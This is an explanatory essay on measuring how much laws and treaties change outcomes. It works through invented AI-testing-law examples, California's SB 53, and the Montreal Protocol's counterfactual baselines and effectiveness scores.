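# Estimating How Much Governance Changes AI Outcomes

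## What it means to ask what governance adds

The impact of AI governance is the difference that laws, regulators and other binding constraints make to how people build and use artificial intelligence, and to the resulting harm or benefit. Economists and legal scholars have spent decades estimating such differences for drugs, factories and banks. For AI the work has barely begun, partly because the laws are new and partly because the outcomes that worry people most have not happened. In all these fields, estimation is difficult partly because nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule.

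For example, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers of the most powerful AI systems to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, release summaries of their risk assessments before they deploy a powerful new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Companies were already doing much of this. A California State Senate press release on the bill listed Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had already voluntarily committed to safety testing. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill and wrote that it would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed.

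Suppose a legislature goes further and requires every such developer to test its models for dangerous capabilities before release. If most of them already do this, what does the law add?

It is hard to say that "most developers already test" without defining what counts as a test. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which a nonprofit and a panel of outside experts grade AI companies, found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covered nine companies, whose grades for risk assessment ranged from C+ (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) to F (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral). These grades are expert opinions of company practice and don't measure danger.

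### The terms

*Governance* here means laws, treaties, standards, regulators and binding company commitments that constrain how a technology is developed or used. A safety policy that a company's managers can rewrite whenever they like counts as ordinary company behaviour because it isn't binding, but it becomes governance once a statute penalises breaking it. SB 53 attaches such penalties to the frameworks that companies publish, so Anthropic keeps a compliance framework for the law separate from its voluntary policy. *Institutional design* means the features of an arrangement that someone can choose, such as enforcement, inspection, membership and penalties.

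The *unmanaged baseline* is the course the technology would have taken without the measure under assessment. "Unmanaged" is a slightly misleading word, because the baseline still contains everything that firms, courts and markets would have done anyway. The *counterfactual effect* is the gap between the two courses:

$$\text{effect} = \text{outcome with the measure} - \text{outcome under the unmanaged baseline}$$

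The *counterfactual value* is what that gap is worth after subtracting the measure's costs and the harms it causes. Governments already attempt a similar calculation before they regulate. The *Consumer's Guide to Regulatory Impact Analysis* describes regulatory impact analyses as weighing the benefits of a proposed rule against its burdens. A testing law could have a real effect and still have a negative value if the tests delayed useful products for months and caught few problems.

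The estimated effect of a law depends heavily on the baseline. In an invented example, nine companies develop advanced models, and six of them test their models without any law requiring it. After a law requires testing, eight companies test and one ignores the law. The law's effect is 8 − 6 = 2 companies, so crediting it with all eight overstates its effect fourfold.

But six is the number of companies testing today, and the baseline is the number that would have tested later without the law. Anthropic argued for SB 53 on the grounds that, as models grew more powerful, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. If competition would have led four of the six to give up testing within two years, the baseline is two companies and the law's effect is six. There is some evidence that company practice can slip in this way. According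 to the Future of Life Institute, by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause development unilaterally near a danger threshold. However, a company can drop a pledge to pause and still continue testing.

Estimates can also be wrong because a law can change what companies do before it takes effect. The same index recorded that several leading developers published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. When companies act early because they expect a law, a count of companies with such frameworks from the month before it takes effect already includes part of the law's effect.

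### From rule to outcome

*Building Better Compliance*, by Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the standard account of how rules take effect, in three steps. First, government adopts and enforces rules. Second, those actions change the behaviour of the people and organisations they target. Third, the changed behaviour improves conditions in the world, such as by reducing bank failures, workplace accidents or pollution. Coglianese writes that rules work only if they change behaviour "from what would have otherwise occurred". This is the same comparison with the unmanaged baseline, and it applies at each step.

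Coglianese's earlier and fuller version, in *Listening • Learning • Leading*, starts further back, with the regulator's own staff and priorities. It also separates substantive outcomes from perceptual ones such as public trust. This distinction matters for AI because a testing law could reassure the public without making any model safer.

Government activity is the easiest part to measure, and Coglianese complains that inquiry too often stops at counting rules, audits and fines, which he calls "bean counting". A year with no enforcement actions could mean that everyone complied, or that nobody complied and nobody checked. Enforcement also rises and falls with the party in the White House, and corporate misconduct is unlikely to follow the same pattern. *Regulation and its metrics* argues more broadly that most measures of regulation rest on ad hoc assumptions or on the priorities of international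 organisations. A count of AI laws passed worldwide has this weakness, since it can double without any developer changing what it does.

Passing a law does not guarantee that companies will follow it. In an essay for Oxford Law Blogs, *To Make Regulation Work, Build Better Compliance* (2023), Coglianese cites estimates that between 35 and 60 percent of regulated parties fail to comply with various environmental rules. When outcomes stay bad, compliance data help show whether the regulator needs to improve enforcement because few firms comply, or rewrite the rule because nearly all of them do.

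Sometimes behaviour and outcome are the same thing. A ban on fraud forbids the very harm it aims to prevent, so a measure of compliance is a measure of success. A testing law is different. A completed test is an *intermediate outcome*, a change in behaviour that may or may not reduce the final harm. Return to the nine companies and suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer who does not test has a 5 percent chance each year of releasing a model with a serious hidden flaw. A test finds such a flaw 60 percent of the time, and a developer who finds one fixes it 80 percent of the time. Each company that the law brings to testing then averts

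$$0.05 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.024$$

flawed releases a year. With two extra companies the law averts about 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years or so. If developers shelved every warning, the last factor would be zero, and so would the law's effect on releases, however many tests it produced. Even a flawed release is one step short of anybody coming to harm.

### Four obstacles to measurement

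**Researchers have no control group for AI governance.** In a drug trial, doctors give the treatment to randomly chosen patients and compare them with patients who didn't get it. Researchers can't compare California with an otherwise identical state that didn't pass SB 53. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) describes AI regulation as an "uncontrolled experiment", in which policymakers propose a measure, observe and adjust without first simulating how firms might adapt to it. Researchers who evaluate older rules have the same problem. *Retrospective Analysis of US Federal Environmental Regulation*, which draws on a review of 24 regulations, describes constructing a credible counterfactual as the most demanding part of an evaluation.

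Comparing places can sometimes stand in for a control group, but this is difficult with AI because developers sell the same model in many countries. The 2026 safety index noted that the European Union leads on AI safety regulation, while Mistral, the top European developer, scored last of the nine companies. This is weak evidence about the effect of European law, because European rules also bind American developers who sell in Europe, so the higher-scoring companies are not an untreated group. One company is also too small a sample to support much of a conclusion.

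**Governments adopt rules in response to the danger the rules address.** Towns put speed cameras at junctions where people crash, so a simple comparison would show more crashes near cameras than elsewhere. SB 53 applies to large companies that build the most powerful systems and exempts smaller ones, so the two groups differed in hazard and resources before the law had any effect. Voluntary standards can look more effective than they are, because careful companies are the most likely to sign. A rule can seem to work or fail because its adopters already differed from everyone else, which is called a *selection effect*.

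**The worst outcomes are rare or have never occurred.** A rule that halved the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent would be a great success, but its effect would be hard to detect from outcomes. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in ten years is $0.99^{10}$, about 90 percent, without the rule, and $0.995^{10}$, about 95 percent, with it. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore favour "the rule works" over "the rule does nothing" by a factor of only 1.05. Reaching a factor of twenty would take nearly 600 consecutive years without one. A catastrophe in any given year would also be weak evidence, because it is only twice as likely without the rule as with it.

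For this reason, evaluators use intermediate outcomes instead, but for AI these are only weakly linked to final harm. Tests before deployment do not always predict how a system behaves in the world, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, which summarizes an international expert review of AI risk. An earlier update to that review, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), states that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm.

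**Several causes act at once.** Coglianese gives the example of air pollution in the United States. Levels of several regulated pollutants fell markedly over fifty years of environmental regulation, and the Environmental Protection Agency has long suggested that its rules deserve the credit. But cheaper labour abroad also drew polluting industries out of the country over that period, so some of the improvement, perhaps a substantial part, would have happened without the rules. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and conclude that a rule failed because outcomes got worse, when they could have been worse still without it.

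Researchers can sometimes separate the causes. Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton, whose work Coglianese describes, studied how the law, the market and local communities each put pressure on polluting firms. The steepest declines they found, 80 to 90 percent for certain discharges, came in response to regulation, not community pressure. Nobody has yet done the same for AI developers, and the number of possible causes is growing. In the first half of 2026, compliance deadlines drew nearer, wrongful-death suits against AI companies increased and the models became markedly more capable, any of which could lead a company to test more.

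### Three questions that people confuse

"Does AI governance work?" can mean at least three things.

One question is whether governance is better than no governance, which we can study by comparing the world with a testing law to the world without it. The invented example of the nine companies makes this comparison.

Another question is whether a well-designed law works better than a badly designed one, which means comparing two worlds that both have a law but with different features. Anthropic's case for SB 53 partly made this comparison. It praised the bill's disclosure requirements in contrast to the prescriptive technical mandates of SB 1047, an earlier California bill. The threshold for coverage is also a design choice. SB 53 sets it at $10^{26}$ computing operations used in training, and Anthropic warned that some powerful models might fall below it. Two laws could each improve outcomes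 a lot compared with no law and still differ little from each other. A badly designed law could also achieve nothing while a well-designed one achieves a lot, in which case the question of how much governance adds compared with none has no single answer.

The remaining question is what one more unit of effort would change, given the present level of effort. If ten inspectors prevent a hundred accidents a year, the average is ten each, but an eleventh may prevent only one, because the first ten went to the worst sites. Added effort can also have a sudden, large effect, as when one more country's signature brings a treaty into force. The change due to one actor's added effort is that actor's *marginal contribution*, and it is usually far smaller than the effect of the whole measure. For example, a campaign that raises a bill's chance of passing from 60 to 62 percent contributes, in expectation,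 2 percent of the law's effect.

A legislator voting on a single bill needs to know how outcomes with governance compare to outcomes without it. Someone drafting the bill needs to know how different designs compare, and a foundation with a grant to give needs to know how much additional governance work would contribute. Evidence that answers one of these questions does not answer the others. Even if we knew that aviation regulators save thousands of lives, we would know almost nothing about the value of hiring one more.

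### The possible answers

A governance measure may have little effect, because developers would have done the same without it or because it changes only paperwork. Technological determinists, who hold that technologies arrive and spread more or less regardless of attempts to steer them, expect this of most governance. But a measure may also have a large effect, for instance by preserving safety practices that competition would have eroded.

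Governance may also do harm. A rule *backfires* when it makes the outcome it targets worse than it would have been without the rule. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) describes one way this could happen, in which an organisation's formal oversight structures multiply while its practical control over the AI systems it uses weakens. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) cites research in which rules meant to make AI more explainable leave both consumers and firms worse off, and full transparency about algorithms harms the people who use them.

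## Choosing the unmanaged baseline: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that restricts the production of chemicals that destroy ozone. A layer of ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer and cataracts. The worst of the chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foams. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020) reports that by 2009 governments had phased out 98 percent of their consumption of the substances the treaty covers.

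That figure compares the world after the treaty with the world before it, but pressure to cut CFC use began well before 1987. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, and public alarm led to bans on CFC aerosols by the late 1970s. In 1985 scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Estimating the treaty's effect requires estimating how much these pressures would have reduced CFC use without it.

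Atmospheric scientists can calculate quite well how a given amount of CFCs affects ozone. Most of the disagreement is about how much people would have produced without the treaty, which depends on what governments and firms would have done.

### Running the atmosphere twice

Studies of the "world avoided" simulate an atmosphere in which nobody controlled these chemicals and compare it with the real one. Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, did this by running one computer model twice. The model divides the air from the ground up to about 60 kilometres into 32 layers and calculates how gases move and react. Both runs cover 1979 to 2013 and use the winds and temperatures recorded in those years.

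In the control run, the researchers used the concentrations of ozone-depleting chemicals measured at the Earth's surface. In the other run, they changed only the production of these chemicals, which grew by 3 percent a year after 1987. The difference in ozone between the two runs is the treaty's effect, provided that production would have grown at that rate without the treaty.

The study can describe particular years because it uses recorded weather. Most earlier studies used climate models that generate their own weather, so they could describe a typical decade but not the spring of 2011. That spring mattered because the Arctic stratosphere had been unusually cold, and cold speeds up ozone destruction.

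Scientists measure the ozone overhead in Dobson units and define an ozone hole as an area where the total is below 220. In March 2011 the lowest Arctic reading was around 230, so there was no hole, and the control run closely matched that reading. In the run without the treaty, the minimum fell below 120 and the low values lasted for months. The resulting Arctic hole covered nearly 20 million square kilometres, about the size of the Antarctic holes of the 1990s and 2000s. By 2013 the simulated Antarctic hole was about 40 percent larger than the real one. Over the populated northern middle latitudes, ozone depletion more than doubled, to about 15 percent. Sunburning ultraviolet would have been 8 to 12 percent higher in the most populated parts of Australia and New Zealand, and over 14 percent higher in northern Europe.

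Severe ozone loss would have cooled the Antarctic stratosphere, and that cooling would have deepened the hole. A model that reuses the real weather can't include this effect, so Chipperfield and colleagues judge that they slightly underestimate how much Antarctic ozone loss the Protocol prevented.

Satellite readings can confirm the control run, which includes the Protocol, but no instrument can check the run without it. McKenzie, Bernhard and colleagues (2019), in *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements*, found that peak ultraviolet levels at clean-air sites had stayed roughly constant for about 20 years. In their models of a world without the Protocol, those levels rose by about 20 percent in the middle latitudes from the early 1990s. The measurements are good evidence that the harm did not occur but much weaker evidence of why, since ultraviolet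 levels would have been just as flat if every country had given up CFCs on its own.

### How fast production would have grown

Three percent is not an inflated figure by the standards of the time. CFC production grew by 12 to 17 percent a year in the period up to 1974, and McKenzie and colleagues call 3 percent modest beside the 3.7 to 4 percent growth of the 1970s and 1980s. But a growth rate that looks reasonable for one year compounds. Over the 26 years from 1987 to 2013,

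$$1.03^{26} \approx 2.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1.01^{26} \approx 1.3$$

Annual production more than doubles at 3 percent growth but rises by less than a third at 1 percent, so the increase that the treaty prevented is about four times as large under the higher assumption.

The choice of growth rate affects the ozone layer less than it affects annual production, at least at first. Most of the major chemicals stay in the atmosphere for decades, so the damage depends mainly on the accumulated total. From 1988 to 2013, total production on the 3 percent path equals about 40 years of output at the 1987 rate, only a third more than the 30 years on the 1 percent path. Chipperfield and colleagues ran a single growth rate, so their paper doesn't show whether an Arctic hole would have opened in 2011 under slower growth, but it seems plausible given how far below the threshold their result fell.

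The assumption matters far more over long periods. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2008), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, let production grow by 3 percent a year from 1974 to 2065, which multiplies it by about 15. In their model, this growth destroys 17 percent of the world's ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. Chipperfield and colleagues think it "quite unlikely" that emissions would have kept growing unchecked until the middle of this century, because evidence of the damage would have mounted and governments would have acted. Their own study stops in 2013, which makes the assumption easier to accept but doesn't remove the problem, because an Arctic ozone hole over northern Europe, Russia and Canada would have been a strong argument for a treaty.

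So the more harm a baseline projects, the less likely it is that people would let it continue. A projection in which harm grows for ninety years and nobody responds overstates what a treaty adds, especially for dangers that people can foresee.

Newman and colleagues accept that nobody can predict how high the concentrations would have gone, and suggest treating their simulation as a range of chlorine levels from which readers can choose. Published baselines differ a lot on when chlorine in the stratosphere reaches 9 parts per billion, two and a half times the real peak at the surface. The date is about 2002 in a 1996 study that assumed growth of 5 to 7 percent, about 2019 in the simulation by Newman and colleagues, and about 2030 in another 2008 study.

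The starting year is a separate choice. A baseline that starts in 1974 removes Molina and Rowland's warning and the aerosol bans that followed, as well as the treaty. *The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate* (Velders, Andersen and colleagues, 2007) explicitly estimates what would have happened if nobody had recognised the link to ozone in 1974 and a series of regulations had not followed. Anyone who quotes the 67 percent figure as the effect of the Montreal Protocol is therefore crediting the 1987 treaty with the effects of the 1974 discovery too. The run by Chipperfield and colleagues comes closer to isolating the treaty because it departs from history only after 1987.

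CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, so estimates of the treaty's benefit to the climate have the same problems. Neale, Hylander and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental consequences of interacting effects of changes in stratospheric ozone*, report new modelling in which uncontrolled emissions add 2.3 °C to global temperature over this century. This result assumes that nobody would act to control emissions for a century. The physics is also uncertain. *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions*, a review of such modelling, notes that climate models poorly reproduce the cooling caused by ozone loss, which offsets part of the warming.

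### Would countries have cut anyway?

Economists have approached the baseline differently, by asking whether governments needed a treaty to cut CFCs at all. The ozone layer is a *public good*, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped to protect it, so each country is tempted to leave the cuts to others. But a rich country with many fair-skinned citizens may gain enough from its own cuts to make them worthwhile anyway. If every country does what is best for itself given what the others are doing, the result is a *Nash equilibrium*. Countries make some cuts in this equilibrium, though usually fewer than would be best for them collectively.

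Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, tested whether the CFC cuts of the late 1980s fitted this pattern. Their Nash equilibrium model predicts that richer countries will cut more, and they found a positive and nearly linear relationship between national income and the size of the cuts. Their earlier working paper, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, reported that income and two measures of national preferences explained most of the variation. On this reading, the treaty's first targets matched what countries were already willing to do, and the baseline for those years is close to what happened.

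The strongest reply comes from Wagner (2009), *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, which showed that many of the emission figures were imputed, meaning that the compilers had estimated them from other information. The imputed figures overstated the cuts compared with those that countries reported to the United Nations Environment Programme. The imputation method also seemed to create a false correlation between income and cuts. When Wagner repeated the analysis with the reported figures, the test did not support a positive linear relationship.

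Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, defended their dataset as the information policymakers had at the time. This is a fair defence of a model of what governments believed about each other, but a less persuasive one of a claim about how much countries cut, because whether the cuts happened is a matter of fact, whatever data policymakers had. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, had already reached the opposite conclusion to Murdoch and Sandler's by comparing the CFC emissions implied with and without cooperation.

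Even with perfect data, the 1997 result would have proved less than it seems to. The treaty may still have caused cuts that were consistent with self-interest, and some governments may have acted early because they expected a treaty, as AI developers did when compliance deadlines approached. The result also covers only the first few years. The parties began with partial cuts and later agreed to end production, and a country willing to give up aerosol cans without a treaty might not have given up refrigerants.

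The history before the treaty gives some support to both sides. Bans on aerosols containing CFCs slowed the growth of CFC production in the 1970s, with no global treaty in force. But voluntary action had dealt with only the easiest use, and by 1980 production was rising again because industry was using more CFCs in foams and refrigeration.

Emissions of CFC-11, one of the main banned chemicals, rose by about 30 percent between the early and mid-2010s, and Solomon and colleagues write that only new production in violation of the treaty can explain the rise. Some of the increase came from eastern China. If somebody still found CFC-11 worth making illegally a quarter-century after the treaty, better substitutes had not removed the demand for it. This is hard to reconcile with a baseline in which CFCs fade away by themselves.

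### The trade restrictions

The Protocol requires its members to ban trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that have not joined. It also provides for restrictions on imports of products that contain them, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. The economist Scott Barrett argued, most fully in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), that these restrictions made the treaty work.

Barrett argues that without trade restrictions, countries are tempted to stay out of the treaty. An outsider benefits from the repaired ozone layer without helping to repair it. It can also attract the CFC factories that members are closing, which undoes part of the members' effort. Trade restrictions reduce this temptation because an outsider loses access to members' markets, and the loss grows as more countries join.

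Suppose, with invented numbers, that joining costs a country 30 more than it gains from its own cuts, and that each member's closed market costs an outsider 1. The country stays out if there are 20 members, because staying out costs it only 20, but joins if there are 40. Its joining then raises the cost of staying out for the remaining outsiders. Membership therefore tends to settle at either a handful of countries or nearly all of them, and the treaty's designers have to get it past the tipping point. The Protocol helped by taking effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

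The threat of trade sanctions also has to be credible, but sanctions usually hurt the countries that impose them. Barrett argued that the Protocol's sanctions were credible because, without them, members would lose factories to non-members and get less ozone protection for their money.

This theory predicts nearly universal membership, and 193 nations had signed by 2008. But other explanations predict it too. Solomon and colleagues list the manageable number of sources, the profitable substitutes that industry developed and the financial help from rich countries. They give most weight to the treaty's flexibility and do not list trade restrictions. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the members had agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the transition. Both countries faced the trade restrictions and the offer of money at the same time, so we can't tell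 from their decisions which one mattered.

In *Why cooperate?*, Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003) tested whether countries' decisions to ratify depended on one another, and rejected free riding as an explanation. This is consistent with Barrett's view, though an absence of free riding could also mean that countries wanted the treaty.

Barrett's claim needs a different baseline from the one Chipperfield and colleagues used. Estimating what the trade restrictions added is a question of institutional design, and it requires comparing the Montreal Protocol with a version that lacked them. Barrett's claim is also compatible with much of what Murdoch and Sandler argued, since a few rich countries could have made the early cuts for their own reasons while the trade restrictions brought in everyone else.

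### Scoring a treaty against its potential

Political scientists have tried to make such comparisons systematic. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* (2003), describe a score that places a treaty between the outcome without it and the best outcome available:

$$E = \frac{\text{actual} - \text{no-regime}}{\text{optimum} - \text{no-regime}}$$

"No-regime" is their term for the unmanaged baseline. A score of 0 means that the treaty changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that it achieved everything a perfect treaty could have. Suppose that emissions would have been 100 without a treaty, are 70 with it, and would be 40 under a perfect one:

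$$E = \frac{70-100}{40-100} = 0.5$$

If countries would have cut to 80 anyway, the score is $(70-80)/(40-80) = 0.25$. Actual emissions are the same in both cases, but lowering the baseline by a fifth halves the treaty's score.

Real scores can be just as fragile. Helm and Sprinz, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (2000), applied the formula to two European agreements on acid rain. Sulphur dioxide emissions fell by 49 percent between 1980 and 1993, but better technology, greater environmental awareness and the collapse of eastern Europe's economies could also have reduced emissions. To estimate how far emissions would have fallen without the sulphur agreement, teams in ten countries interviewed senior experts from government, environmental groups and universities, and a specialist on the agreements supplied estimates for the whole region. The estimates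 averaged 41 percent, so the agreement gets credit for the remaining 8 percentage points.

The optimum in this study comes from economic reasoning. Without cooperation, a country reduces pollution until the cost of removing one more unit equals the damage that the unit does at home. With full cooperation, it goes on until the cost equals the damage that the unit does everywhere:

$$\text{alone: } -C_i'(E_i) = t_{ii}\,d_i \qquad\quad \text{together: } -C_i'(E_i) = \sum_j t_{ij}\,d_j$$

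Here $-C_i'(E_i)$ is the cost to country $i$ of cutting one more unit of emissions, $t_{ij}$ is the share of its pollution that lands in country $j$, and $d_j$ is the harm that country $j$'s government attaches to one more unit landing there. Helm and Sprinz took the experts' baseline as the "alone" outcome, inferred each $d_j$ from it, and used those values to calculate the "together" outcome. This gave an optimal cut of 62 percent and a score of 0.39 for sulphur dioxide, and a score of 0.31 for nitrogen oxides.

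These scores assume that damage rises faster and faster as pollution accumulates. If damage rises at a constant rate instead, the optimum moves further away and the scores fall to 0.24 and 0.11. The baseline matters at least as much. If the sulphur optimum stays at 62 but the experts' baseline was off by five percentage points in either direction, the score is 0.5 with a no-regime cut of 36 percent and about 0.19 with a cut of 46 percent. An error of that size is easy to imagine in an estimate of what twenty-odd governments would have done without the regime. Because the optimum is calculated from the baseline, an error in the baseline also affects the optimum.

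Oran Young, a scholar of international institutions, objected to the method on several grounds. A game can have more than one Nash equilibrium, so the theory may not give a single baseline. Assuming no cooperation at all is a worst case, which exaggerates the treaty's effect. The game also leaves out population, economic growth and new technology. Hovi and colleagues conceded much of this but replied that every theory in political science omits something and that Young had offered no better one. They added that a biased baseline can still support comparisons, such as whether a change in a treaty's rules helped, if the bias is about the same before and after the change. Young (2003), in *Determining Regime Effectiveness*, agreed that the score has much to recommend it as a concept but argued that the basic problems with the baseline and the optimum remained. Grundig (2012), in *Dealing with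 the temporal domain of regime effectiveness*, later argued that the score does not deal adequately with time either.

The ozone case shows another limitation of the score. On a scale where consumption in 1987 is 100, actual consumption after the phase-out was 2 and the optimum is zero. If consumption would otherwise have grown to 216, the treaty prevented 214 units and scores 0.99. If countries would have cut to 30 by themselves, the treaty prevented only 28 units but still scores 0.93. When a problem is almost solved, the score stays close to 1 under nearly any baseline. It then measures how much of the remaining problem the treaty dealt with, and is a poor guide to how much the treaty added.

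### Frozen policy, continued trend or later action

The simplest baseline holds emissions at their level when the treaty was signed, much as the US Environmental Protection Agency held pollution controls at 1970 levels to assess the Clean Air Act. *20 Questions* (2010), a guide from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), uses the fall in emissions from their 1987 level as a "conservative measure" of the emissions the treaty avoided. Later NOAA scenarios instead assume that emissions would have kept growing by 2 or 3 percent a year.

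A frozen baseline is conservative only if production would have grown without the Protocol. If countries would have made cuts voluntarily or signed a treaty later, a frozen baseline overstates the Protocol's effect. The table below compares these possibilities, using a simplified treaty that cuts production linearly to zero over ten years. Quantities are in years of production at the 1987 rate, and the last two baselines are invented.

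| Baseline after 1987 | Production in 2013 (1987 = 1) | Total, 1988–2013 | Avoided by the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at the 1987 level | 1.0 | 26.0 | 21.5 |
| Growth of 1% a year | 1.3 | 29.8 | 25.3 |
| Growth of 3% a year | 2.2 | 39.7 | 35.2 |
| Growth of 3%, then the same treaty ten years late | 0 | 17.9 | 13.4 |
| Voluntary cuts to half by 1997, then no change | 0.5 | 15.3 | 10.8 |

The treaty prevents a lot of production in every row, so the conclusion that it helped is fairly secure, but the size of the effect varies by a factor of more than three. Whether anybody would have acted later accounts for more of that range than the growth rate, which is the assumption the modelling papers state most carefully.

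Analysts can narrow the choice with a "minimal-rewrite rule", one of several tests that Hovi and colleagues recommend. Under this rule, a baseline should change as little of the historical record as possible. For the Montreal Protocol, this means removing the 1987 agreement but keeping the 1974 discovery that CFCs could deplete ozone, the aerosol bans and the Antarctic ozone hole. With all of these in place, CFC production probably would not have grown without interruption for 26 years. Countries probably would not have phased out CFCs almost completely by 2009 either, since production recovered after the aerosol bans. The most credible baseline seems to be a later treaty or one with fewer members. Measured against that baseline, the Protocol's effect is smaller than the world-avoided studies imply but still large.

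In the invented example of the AI testing law, the baseline of six companies was frozen, and the baseline of two continued a decline. A later-action baseline would start with the same decline but allow for a lawsuit or serious accident that pushes companies back to testing after, say, five years. The law would then deserve credit for the testing during those five years and any harm it prevented in that time, but not for everything afterwards.

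## Separating the effect of a rule from who adopts it

Almost every country joined the Montreal Protocol, so researchers had to use models to estimate what would have happened without it. Most rules have some non-adopters, who can be compared with the adopters. That comparison may be biased, because whatever led the non-adopters to stay out may also have affected how much they polluted.

### An apparent effect of 20 and a true effect of 5

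Take an invented treaty to cut a pollutant. Over ten years the members' average emissions fall from 100 to 70, while the non-members' fall from 100 to 90. *Difference-in-differences* subtracts the second change from the first:

$$(70-100)-(90-100)=-20$$

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession or cheaper gas, and leaves an apparent effect of 20. But suppose the members signed partly because they already planned to close coal plants, and would have reached 75 without a treaty. The treaty's true effect is then 5, and the other 15 is a selection effect.

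The method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the treaty the members' emissions would have changed by as much as the non-members' did. Nobody can observe this directly, but earlier data often show when the assumption fails. If members' emissions were already falling faster before the treaty, the assumption is probably wrong. Researchers can also run a placebo test by repeating the calculation as if the members had signed five years earlier. If the test shows a reduction in emissions, something other than the treaty was causing it. Passing these tests isn't proof, because the two groups' emissions can follow the same trend for a decade and then diverge when countries in one group elect new governments.

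The treaty can also affect the non-members. If a factory that emits 5 units moves from a member to a non-member, the members' total falls by 5 and the non-members' rises by 5. Comparing the two changes then gives an effect of 10, although total emissions haven't changed. Cuts made in anticipation of the treaty usually make the estimate too low, because a comparison that starts at signing leaves them out.

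### Synthetic controls and interrupted time series

A *synthetic control* replaces the plain average of the outsiders with a weighted mix of them, chosen to resemble the treated country before it adopted the rule. Suppose half the non-members in the example had flat emissions before and after the treaty, and the other half cut theirs by 2 units a year throughout, from 100 to 80 over the treaty's ten years. Members were cutting by 1.5 units a year before they signed. A mix of one quarter flat countries and three quarters falling ones reproduces that decline, and ten years later it reaches

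$$0.25 \times 100 + 0.75 \times 80 = 85$$

The estimated effect drops from 20 to 15. The mix corrects for selection that shows up in past emissions, but it can't correct for governments deciding, just before they signed, to close coal plants.

The method assumes that a mix of outside countries that tracked the members before the treaty would have kept tracking them afterwards without the treaty. A poor fit in the earlier years is one sign of failure, and it is unavoidable if the treated country is more extreme than every available outsider. For example, no mix of countries cutting by 2 units a year or less can reproduce one that was cutting by 3. Applying the method to each outsider in turn can reveal another sign. If countries that did not sign the treaty also show gaps of 15, a gap of 15 for the members is weak evidence that the treaty had an effect.

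An *interrupted time series* can do without outsiders. It fits a trend to the treated group's own history and asks whether the trend breaks when the rule arrives:

$$Y_t = a + bt + cD_t + d(t-T)D_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is emissions in year $t$, $T$ is the year of the rule, $D_t$ is 0 before that year and 1 from then on, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random variation. The coefficient $b$ is the trend before the rule, $c$ is any sudden jump, and $d$ is any change in slope. In the example, the earlier trend would have taken members' emissions from 100 to 85, so the estimate is again 15.

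This works only if the old trend would have continued without the rule and nothing else important changed at the same time. Both assumptions are doubtful if the trend breaks before the rule, or breaks just as sharply in years when nothing happened. Researchers can add a series for outsiders to check for shocks that hit everyone, but they must then decide again who counts as an outsider.

In this example, none of the methods gets close to 5. They all rely on past behaviour, and the plan that led the members to make cuts had not yet affected their emissions.

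### Promises that are easy to keep

The members of the invented treaty could have a perfect compliance record. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) criticizes a group of scholars, which it calls the managerial school, for drawing optimistic conclusions from such records. They had found that countries mostly keep their treaty commitments with little enforcement, and inferred that enforcement doesn't matter much.

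The paper compares this to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. If an orchestra loses most of its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes, the rehearsals may have been useless, or the orchestra may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments choose which agreements they sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating ones they expect to break.

Downs and colleagues therefore measure a treaty's *depth*, or how far it requires countries to depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that requires members to reach 70 when they were heading for 75 has a depth of 5, whatever the compliance rate.

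Their model of a trade agreement shows why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to lower them. Each gains from the agreement but would gain more in the short run by cheating while the other complies. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the agreement. The only punishment for cheating is a return to high tariffs. Sustaining a 5 percent cut takes the threat of a two-period punishment, and even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern would explain why countries comply with shallow treaties without enforcement and why that record is a poor guide to compliance with deeper ones.

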